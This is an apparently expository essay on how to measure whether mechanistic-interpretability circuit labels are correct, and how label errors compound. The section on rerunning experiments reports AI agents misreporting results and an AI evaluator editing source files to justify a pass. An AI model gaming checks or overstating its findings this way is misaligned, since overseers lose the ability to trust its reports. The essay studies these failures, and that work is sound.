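Testing a circuit published after the model's training cutoff is a more direct control for memorisation. Khan and colleagues did this in their case study on sums in Llama-3-8B. Their main benchmark avoided the problem by using circuits built from programs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compares tasks of the same difficulty from before and after the cutoff. It found no strong sign of memorisation, but the cutoff dates were approximate and the samples were small. A similar comparison for circuit analysis would be even less precise because so few of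 its tasks are well studied.

An agent with web access could find the paper during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that conduct research, warns that such searches inflate scores even when the benchmark was not in the training data. Haklay and colleagues avoided this by giving Claude no search tool. But their appendix lists the heads and roles for all six circuits, so training data that includes text from after March 2026 may contain the entire answer key in one place.

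### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head's query and key weights (KQ) determine where it attends, while its value and output weights (OV) determine what it copies from there. The test exchanges each set separately and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

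dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ × ( √JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap) )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Haklay and colleagues measured these distances on 40 prompts per task. In the indirect-object circuit, name mover 10.0 was closer to the other name movers than to heads from other groups.

The silhouette score turns the distances into a score for a whole grouping. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Then

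silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.25, the head scores 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads in each circuit. The "Later years" circuit is missing from the table, presumably because all its heads belong to one group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
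|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the score measures something real. But they still score low, and on the coloured objects task they do no better than the systems' average. Some of the systems' best runs score higher than the published groups, though picking the best of many runs favours the systems.

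Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between silhouette and component assignment accuracy was 0.74 for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other tasks. For Pythia-160M it was only 0.03. Four of the seven published groups in the Pythia circuit contain a single head, which may be part of the reason. Head 2.6 is alone in one of these groups, so the swap test can't help settle whether it is a previous-token head.

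The larger limitation is that the swap test doesn't use the descriptions, so a wrong description doesn't lower the score. In entity tracking, for example, the published groups score well above the systems' groups, even though many of the "value fetcher" heads don't consistently behave as their label suggests. These heads may well belong together under a better label.

The distance also fails to distinguish between heads that barely affect the output, because exchanging them changes little even if they do different things. A large group of weak heads could therefore look coherent. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

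### Rerunning the experiments

A reviewer can also check an analysis's evidence without comparing its conclusions with anyone else's. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues call this execution-grounded evaluation in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026). Their system, MechEvalAgent, is built on Claude Code and receives the research plan, code, data and report. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the results, and whether the findings hold on a new model or new data. The agent that repeats the experiments can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

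Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half investigating open questions, and human researchers wrote the other ten.

In one of the replications, an agent studying the indirect-object circuit concluded that its results "strongly supported" the published hypothesis. But its own code showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so the wrong name's logit was slightly higher on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered from the literature. A judge that compared only the agent's conclusion with the published account might well have given it full marks.

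Other problems appeared only when MechEvalAgent ran the code. In a study of acronyms, the original agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but the replication got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and didn't report this. Here the omission made the circuit look worse, but the same kind of omission could make a bad circuit look good.

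Human experts applied the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. Its pass-or-fail decisions agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that were given only the report or couldn't run the code, mostly because they gave too many failing verdicts. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each piece of research. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for work by agents and about an hour for work by human researchers.

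Some of the 51 extra failures may not be real. MechEvalAgent evaluated everything three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, so it had more chances to find one than the human experts did. Many of the disagreements were about whether repeated blocks of code were redundant, which hardly affects whether an explanation is true. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each piece of research had only one reviewer. MechEvalAgent also tended to be lenient. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

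Rerunning an experiment can show that a claim lacks support, but it can miss a wrong label if the original test was too weak. The checklist's generalisation test is also easy to pass, because a finding needs to hold on only one new example and the evaluator can try up to three. If head 2.6 attends most to the previous token in 42% of texts, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%.

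## How accurate a single label is

Counting wrong labels requires first choosing how often a label must hold to count as correct. For example, whether "previous-token head" is the wrong label for a head that attends most to the previous token in 42% of texts depends on that threshold.

### What counts as an error

An account covers a set of inputs, and a label specifies which of those inputs the node should be active on. The label fails on an input if it fits the input but the node is inactive, or if the node is active but the label doesn't fit. If the label also describes an effect on the output, it can fail because that effect is absent or different. A label is in error when such failures exceed a tolerance set beforehand. Some tolerance is necessary because hardly any node matches a short phrase on every input.

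*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the first two failures with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron | Activating pictures that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| cat | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
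| animal | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

"Animal" is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" are too narrow. The second column is the label's precision and the third is its recall. Measuring only precision doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", and measuring only recall doesn't distinguish it from "animal".

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label, "third-person singular verbs", was too broad. The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the label did not activate it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a label that was too narrow. GPT-4 had labelled a neuron in GPT-2 XL as responding to small or minor changes, but the neuron was about equally active on words such as "drastic" and "enormous".

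Some labels are true only of the node's strongest activations. GPT-4 labelled another of these neurons "days of the week", and the label scored at least 0.8 in a test where half the texts came from the neuron's strongest activations. On other texts, the neuron often did not activate on a day unless the word "on" came before it, and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". An annotator who saw only the top examples would have had little reason to suspect either pattern.

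A label can also be right about what triggers a node but miss what the node does, which is how two features for "green" could look alike but have different effects. In the graph that Patel and colleagues made for the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on the names of states and promotes the word "governor". "U.S. states" would be an accurate label for its trigger, but "say governor", the label GPT-5 mini generated, is more useful for predicting the effect of an intervention. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found, using steering tests, that descriptions written from activating texts fail to capture features' effects on the output. Descriptions that combined evidence about inputs and outputs were best at capturing both triggers and effects.

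Finally, a label may be true on other inputs but not on the prompt in question. The same Dallas graph contains a feature labelled "capital (economics)", which usually responds to "capital" in texts about loans and markets, but the prompt is about a capital city. In such cases, the annotation pipeline groups features for the wrong sense of a word under a name like "capital (general)".

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels

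Huang and colleagues ran the first thorough test of machine-written labels. OpenAI had used its explainer and simulator method to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. About 1,700 of those labels, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of them.

In the observational mode, a label counts as a prediction that the neuron is active on all the strings that fit it and on no others:

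precision = (strings that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (strings that fit the label)

recall = (strings that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (strings that activate the neuron)

The researchers measured precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. They measured recall by searching a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fit the label. A manual check found over 95% of the test sentences valid.

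GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that the neuron was active on about two-thirds of the strings that fit its label. Their average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the strings that activated the neuron fit the label. The resulting F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly assigned labels, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. Labels about the form of words, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Most of the activations outside the label belonged to another coherent concept, as one would expect if a neuron represents several things at once.

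Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher score didn't help in choosing among the labels people would trust most. The score may still be useful across all neurons, because these labels had all scored at least 0.8, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation.

The intervention mode tests whether the model uses the neuron to carry the concept in the label. It requires

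τ(*N*(*b*, *s*)) = τ(*N*(*s*))

for every base prompt *b* and source prompt *s*. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the model's output after an interchange intervention on the neuron, *N*(*s*) is its ordinary output on *s*, and τ here extracts the relevant behaviour from the output. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The score is interchange intervention accuracy over 256 pairs for each task.

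The researchers found no task on which changing one neuron was enough, so they also swapped many neurons at once, chosen by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones; the only exception was numbers. Neurons chosen by their measured activity on the relevant words had far more effect, so the network contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels did a poor job of identifying them. Using single neurons as the unit is part of the problem, since a concept spread over hundreds of neurons can't depend much on any one.

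These error rates come from labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for the neurons of an old model. They don't apply to labels that newer models write for dictionary features.

### The August 2026 annotation study

Patel and colleagues scored groups of features in 15 attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated. For every group, GPT-5 mini described each member feature and then wrote one description of the whole group. In the feature detection test, it then read the group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. In the text detection test, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate features in the group.

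| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | n/a |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | n/a |

GPT-5 mini wrote new descriptions for the human groups too, so the 66.6% score measures how recognisable those groups are, not how well the human annotators worded their labels. Random groups score twice as high as guessing on feature detection, probably because a description written from a group's members gives clues about them even when the members have nothing in common.

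The pipeline found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. A program counted a success when the expected name appeared in a group's label, and the researchers corrected its matching errors by hand. GPT-5 mini was instructed to name groups only from the feature descriptions, but it had also seen the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, so it may have expected a group called "Texas". The result also covers only one label per graph, so it doesn't show how many of the others were wrong.

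The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for exact single-digit addition. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the pipeline's 1,885 group labels described any arithmetic mechanism. Nearly two thirds described surface features of the text, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet on 20 of the graphs for these problems, the groups scored 87% for feature detection, close to the best result in the table. Labels like "digit tokens" are easy to match to the right features even though they are too coarse to explain how the model computes the sum. For a feature that is active only when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, "digit tokens" is also too broad by the definition above.

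### Labels for dictionary features since 2025

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a yes-or-no verdict on a large set of labels. Three language models each wrote an explanation for all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability experts then independently judged whether the explanations were faithful and, if not, what had gone wrong.

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
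|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Explanations missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |

Each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgments to roughly 16,000 others. The results therefore don't establish that half of all labels are wrong. The experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a version of F1 that weights every category equally, measured against a reference set that one author compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier's verdicts scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The features that the experts inspected were also not a random sample, because the software deliberately showed them ambiguous cases.

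The more reliable finding is that the experts mostly blamed the features rather than the explanations. No annotator can write a correct short label for a feature with no pattern, but an annotator writing a circuit account can leave such features out. Patel and colleagues' pipeline grouped 60% of the dictionary features in its graphs for capitals, compared with only 22% of raw neurons. Some of those left out were merely irrelevant to the prompt. Still, because of this filtering, the error rate across a whole dictionary probably overstates the error rate among labels that reach a finished account.

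Other studies count errors per input instead of per label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating texts. If a feature is inactive on many texts that resemble its known examples, even a label that describes those examples perfectly would be too broad.

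Whether a feature is active also depends on how the input is worded. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma-3-27B features that had topic labels on Neuronpedia and were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence. These features were inactive on 7% to 15% of English rewordings, depending on the layer, and on up to 35% of Serbian versions written in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a Serbian sentence about a Polish skier written in Latin letters, but not on the same sentence in Cyrillic. Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier in it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained small TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that rare features stayed active on only 59% to 65% of paraphrases, while common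 ones stayed active on at least 96%.

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, so a label isn't wrong for that graph just because it doesn't cover the feature's activations on other text. The omission becomes an error when the author extends the explanation to other wordings or languages.

Abstract labels seem especially likely to be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is how earlier studies had identified "reasoning features". For each feature, they took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few words that strongly activated the feature. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A language model then built counterexamples for the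 remaining features, including paraphrases of real reasoning that no longer activated them. None of the features met the study's deliberately strict criteria for representing reasoning.

### Why these scores are not the probability that a label is true

A detection score depends on the distractors (the wrong options shown to the judge). Patel and colleagues drew theirs from features in the same graph that the annotator had left ungrouped. If the distractors are about punctuation, the judge can easily match the feature to the label "Texas", or even to the wrong label "Southern states". If they are about Oklahoma and Houston, the judge may pick the wrong feature even with a good label. The score also depends on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5 mini, the scores for the same human groups changed to 58.3% on feature detection and 72.0% on text detection.

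The problem is easy to state as an equation. Let *p* be the share of labels that are true, *t* the chance that a true label passes the test and *f* the chance that a false one does. The overall pass rate *s* is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose that *s* is 80.8%, the automatic score for the 50 most influential features, and that true labels pass 95% of the time.

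| False labels that pass | Implied share of true labels |
|---|---|
| 22.1% | 81% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 70% | 43% |

The first row uses the score for random groups. Real label errors are usually near misses, such as "Southern states" for "Texas", and these probably pass much more often than random groups. Nobody has measured how often near misses pass, so 80.8% could correspond to very different error rates.

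A correlation score has no threshold above which a label counts as correct. For example, a neuron that is active only on "2000" might be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half of the strings it covers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out that this label would still usually get a perfect score on a test of five top-activating texts and five random ones, because the random texts would rarely contain "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the error.

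Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness by adding random inputs to the set that a correct label covers, doubling its size. The correlation fell noticeably for only 60% of units when half the texts came from the top activations, but for nearly all units when the texts were sampled evenly. Sampling evenly therefore makes the correlation a better way to compare two labels, but someone still has to decide whether a correlation of 0.7 is good enough.

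An average precision of 0.64 is compatible with different shares of true labels. All 300 labels might each be right about 64% of the time, or 64% of them might be perfect and the rest worthless. If the tolerance for error is strict, an account that needs five correct labels would have some chance of getting them in the second case and perhaps none in the first.

Labels can also score highly when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that dictionaries trained on randomly initialised networks often got label scores similar to those for trained networks. The labels for random networks may accurately describe which texts activate a feature, but they can't describe a step in a learned computation.

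### A measurement that would give an error rate

The error rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the number checked. The labels should be a random sample from finished circuit accounts. Sampling from the whole dictionary would bring in many features that no annotator would include in an account, and sampling only high-scoring or ambiguous labels would bias the result.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a correct label before testing. One possible rule is that the node must be active on at least 90% of inputs that fit the label and on at most 10% of near misses, such as prompts about Oklahoma for the label "Texas". If the label describes an effect, strengthening the node should produce that effect in at least 90% of trials. These trials should use texts on which the node is already active, as the output score in *From Input to Output* (2026) does, because the account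 is about what the node does when it is active. To test an account of a single prompt, the researcher could make small edits to that prompt. For example, replacing Dallas with Denver should switch off a "Texas" node but leave a "capital" node active.

If 30 of 200 labels failed, the error rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. Smaller samples give much wider intervals. In Khan and colleagues' study of sums in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of ten component descriptions fully right. Even if those ten components were a random sample, the same calculation would give an interval of 49% to 94% for its true success rate.

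Researchers could use detection tests to estimate the share of true labels with less effort if they first measured *t* and *f*. To measure them, they could take labels known to be true from compiled models and write plausible wrong labels for the same nodes. The equation above would then convert a pass rate into an estimate, provided that the invented errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that the test works similarly on natural networks.

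The rate would apply only to the kind of label, annotator and dictionary in the sample. Even retraining the dictionary can change which features there are to label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run. The researcher should also record which account each label came from, because a single error rate doesn't show whether wrong labels tend to occur together.

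## How label errors add up along a chain

The account of the Dallas circuit uses five labels. If each label in an account is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them are right is

P(all right) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9, five labels are all correct 59% of the time and ten labels 35% of the time. A label counts as correct if it stays within a tolerance set beforehand. The detection and correlation scores from label studies are not values of *p*, so they don't belong in the formula.

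| Chance that one label is right | 2 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a 90% chance of getting all ten labels right, an annotator has to get each one right about 99% of the time.

If some labels are more reliable than others, their separate probabilities replace the repeated *p*. If four labels are certain to be right and the fifth has a 50% chance, the average is still 0.9, but the whole account has only a 50% chance of being fully right. An average error rate can therefore make an account look more reliable than it is when one label is much less reliable than the rest, as may well be the case with abstract labels.

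### When errors are not independent

Independence is a doubtful assumption. Without it, five labels at 0.9 could all be right with any probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The upper limit is 0.9 because all five can't be right more often than any one of them is. For the lower limit, each label is wrong 10% of the time, so at least one is wrong at most 5 × 10% = 50% of the time. The chance reaches 50% only if no two errors ever occur in the same account. For *n* labels, the limits are

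1 − *n*(1 − *p*) ≤ P(all right) ≤ *p*

with zero as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative. Ten labels at 0.9 could all be right 90% of the time or never.

The table applies this to 100 accounts with five labels each. At *p* = 0.9, every row has 50 wrong labels out of 500.

| How the 50 wrong labels are spread | Accounts with no wrong label | Wrong labels per faulty account |
|---|---|---|
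| Never two in the same account | 50 | 1 |
| Independently | 59 | 1.2 |
| Five in each of ten accounts | 90 | 5 |

The same arithmetic applies to inputs, so an account can fall far short of a standard that each of its labels meets. Suppose the standard is to hold on 90% of the inputs the account covers, and all five labels only just meet it. If no two labels fail on the same input, the account holds on only half of the inputs.

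Labels from one annotator probably share errors. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini names all the groups in a graph, so if it misidentifies the prompt's topic, several labels may be wrong. Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, carries its earlier conclusions forward, which could have the same effect. A bad dictionary could lead even separate annotators to make the same errors.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 5% of accounts the annotator misunderstands the task and gets every label wrong. In the rest, errors are independent and each label is right 94.7% of the time, which keeps overall accuracy at about 90%. All five labels are then right in 0.95 × 0.947⁵, or about 72%, of accounts, compared with 59% if all errors were independent.

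Shared errors are harder to notice than isolated ones. A single wrong label often contradicts its neighbours, but five labels based on the same misunderstanding can be fully consistent with each other. If one annotator wrote all the labels, their consistency is only weak evidence that they are right.

Editing could have the opposite effect. If a reviewer sends back every account with two or more odd-looking labels but accepts those with only one, the remaining errors are spread thinly across accounts. The share of accounts with no errors is then closer to the lowest possible for that error rate.

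For an annotator who works through the nodes in order, there is an exact formula that doesn't assume independence:

P(all right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given the first) × P(third right, given the first two) × …

If an annotator gets the first of five labels right 90% of the time, and each later label right 95% of the time when all the earlier ones are right, they get all five right 73% of the time. The same annotator may do much worse after a mistake, but this calculation doesn't show that because it includes only cases with no earlier mistakes.

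Researchers could estimate the dependence between label errors from pairs of labels. If two labels in the same account are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of accounts. If both are instead wrong in 5%, the correlation between their errors is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44. None of the label studies discussed so far reports this correlation.

### Harmless labels and broken links

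The product rule treats every label as essential. In the Llama-3-8B circuit for sums, several of the ten components had little effect individually, so a wrong label on one of them would hardly change predictions about the output. If only six of the ten labels matter, and each has a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 53%, compared with 35% for all ten. The other four labels could still be wrong. Which figure to use depends on whether the reader wants to predict the output or to know what every component does.

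An account can also predict the output correctly because two of its errors cancel. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared over thirty ways of scoring explanations. The tests included small systems paired with false explanations that are hard to catch. Four of these cases correspond closely to faults in a circuit account.

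| Fault | Real mechanism | False explanation | Intervention that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong intermediate step | *m* = 2*x*, *z* = *m* + 3 | *m* = 3*x*, *z* = ⅔*m* + 3 | set *m* to 6: *z* is 9, explanation predicts 7 |
| Wrong link | *m* = 2*x* + 1, *y* = 3*x* + 2 | *m* = 2*x* + 1, *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 | with *x* = 2, set *m* to 9: *y* stays at 8, explanation predicts 14 |
| Wrong about values that never occur | *y* = 1 if *m* is at least 2; inputs only produce *m* = 0 or 2 | *y* = 1 if *m* is at least 1 | set *m* to 1: *y* is 0, explanation predicts 1 |
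| Hidden backup path | *y* = 1 if *m* = 1, or if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1 | *y* = *m* | with *m* and *b* at 0, set *a* to 1: *y* is 1, explanation predicts 0 |

In the first row, an input of *x* = 3 gives *z* = 9 in both versions, although *m* is 6 in the real system and 9 in the explanation. The explanation's second step undoes the error in its first. A language model could make a similar pair of mistakes about Dallas, such as labelling the middle node "the South" and then describing the next node as picking Austin for places in the South. HYVE's results also suggest that an annotator can describe the whole task correctly while getting parts of it wrong.

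Interchange interventions don't reveal the first fault. If we copy *m* from a run with *x* = 5, we insert 10 into the real system and 15 into the explanation, and both output 13. In Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues' tests, interchange intervention accuracy did not detect this fault. Setting *m* to a chosen number exposes it, as does comparing the intermediate values directly.

In the second row, the explanation gives the right value of *m* and of *y* for every input, so both labels are correct. But *m* has no effect on *y*, because each depends on *x* separately. The copy of "Texas" that Zahedi and colleagues found at the final token in Gemma-3-4B-it may be a real example of this.

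An account therefore needs correct links as well as correct labels. The Dallas diagram has five labels and five arrows. If each of these ten parts independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole diagram has about a 35% chance of being right.

### Parallel paths

Some accounts describe two or more routes to the same answer. Suppose that there are two, and that each description has a 0.8 chance of being right, independently of the other. Then

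P(at least one right) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

P(both right) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Without independence, the first probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and the second anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contains a route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If an account claims only that Haiku uses at least one of these routes, the figure is 0.96, because one correct description is enough. If it claims that both routes operate, the figure drops to 0.64, because both descriptions must be correct. Predicting what happens when a researcher blocks one route also generally requires both descriptions to be correct.

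Routes that share a node are less independent than they look. Imagine two routes with three labels each, all right with probability 0.9. If the routes have no labels in common, each is fully right with probability 0.73, and at least one is right with probability 0.93. If both end at the same "say Austin" node, a wrong label there spoils both descriptions, and the probability falls to

0.9 × (1 − 0.19²) = 0.87

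where 0.19 is the chance that at least one of a route's two remaining labels is wrong.

Two arrows that lead into the same node are sometimes both necessary, rather than alternatives. The Dallas circuit needs both "Texas" and "capital" to produce "Austin", so their probabilities multiply, as they do for two steps in a chain.

Backup paths can keep a network's answer stable under ablation, but an explanation that omits them will wrongly predict that the answer changes. In the last row of the table of faults, the explanation *y* = *m* is right as long as *a* and *b* keep their usual values, and fails as soon as one of them changes. Versions of Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues' score that never changed the variables left out of the explanation missed this fault.

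### Errors that have a size

Some errors are a matter of degree. A "Texas" supernode might also be slightly active for Oklahoma, or an account might predict an activation of 0.8 when the real value is 0.9. The effect of such an error on the final prediction depends on how strongly later steps respond to it.

Let *y*ᵢ be the network's value after step *i*, so that *y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₋₁), and let *z*ᵢ be the value that the account predicts, so that *z*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ₋₁). Two more quantities describe each step:

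- εᵢ is the largest difference between *f*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ when both receive the same input.
- *L*ᵢ is the sensitivity of *f*ᵢ, the most its output can change for each unit of change in its input.

The total error after step *i*, written *e*ᵢ, has two sources. The step passes on the error it receives, enlarged by a factor of at most *L*ᵢ, and the account's description of the step adds at most εᵢ:

*e*ᵢ ≤ *L*ᵢ*e*ᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

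For three steps that start without any error, this gives

*e*₃ ≤ *L*₂*L*₃ε₁ + *L*₃ε₂ + ε₃

The sensitivities of all later steps multiply each error. The table shows the result when every step adds an error of 0.1.

| Source of the error | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Most the total can be | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.175 |

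Sensitivity can matter more than chain length. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the total error stays below 0.2 however long the chain is, but at a sensitivity of 2, it could reach about 102 after ten steps. Early errors contribute most to the total when sensitivity is high, and late ones do when it is low.

These totals are upper limits. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and a step that responds strongly to one kind of change may not respond to another.

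The calculation works better for predicted activations or probabilities than for predicted words. If "Austin" leads by a wide margin, a small upstream error doesn't change the answer, so the sensitivity is zero, but if two answers are almost tied, a tiny error can switch them. An account's predicted activations can therefore be far off while it still predicts the right capital, and it can then get the answer wrong on a similar prompt.

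### Summaries of summaries

Errors also build up when someone simplifies a description repeatedly. An annotator does this by labelling features, summarising the labels into supernodes, and turning the supernodes into a story. Each version describes the whole computation from input to output, but in less detail than the one before. Researchers who study causal abstraction have worked out how the errors in these descriptions combine.

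Causal abstraction requires a detailed model's result, translated into a coarse model's terms, to match the coarse model's result. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines the error as the largest distance between these two results over all permitted interventions and background conditions. In its main example, the detailed model covers winds and sea temperatures at many places in the Pacific. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for sea temperature, with El Niño as one possible value.

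The total error depends on the order of the steps. If the summary is exact and the explanation built on it is off by at most α, the total error is also at most α. If the detailed description is off by α and an exact summary follows, the total error can reach *k*α, where *k* is the largest factor by which the summary can multiply a difference. For example, suppose an activation is 0.51 but the feature-level description predicts 0.49. A supernode label that assigns 1 ("Texas") to activations above 0.5 and 0 ("not Texas") to the rest would turn this difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1, so *k* would be at least 50.

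Beckers and colleagues also show that some inaccurate summaries can't be split into an exact summary and a separate inaccuracy. It may therefore be impossible to attribute the whole error to one stage.

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) argue that a good measure of error should guarantee that the total error is no larger than the sum of the errors at each stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, doesn't guarantee this. Their example is a room with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, and a temperature from 1 to 100. The first simplification drops the influence of one air conditioner, and the second drops that of the other.

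With both air conditioners set to 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each stage is arbitrarily small.

This happens because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first model in the comparison. The chance of a temperature above 1 is 39% in the original model, about 17% in the middle one and about 1% in the last. (The paper gives the last figure as 0.01%, which doesn't match its formulas.) The second comparison weights outcomes by the middle model's probabilities, so it penalises the last model for nearly ruling out high temperatures less than a comparison with the original would.

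Rischel and Weichwald instead use the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives errors of 0.20 and 0.22 for the two stages and 0.37 overall, within the sum of 0.42. This measure works because it has two properties:

- The direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through a third.
- Putting two distributions through the same later process never moves them further apart.

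The second property rules out the stretching that *k* describes.

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves the same kind of limit for four measures of error. It also shows that the total error can be smaller than the error of the first stage. If the first simplification changes a mechanism and the second happens to change it back, the final model has no error. A good final explanation therefore doesn't prove that the supernode labels behind it were right.

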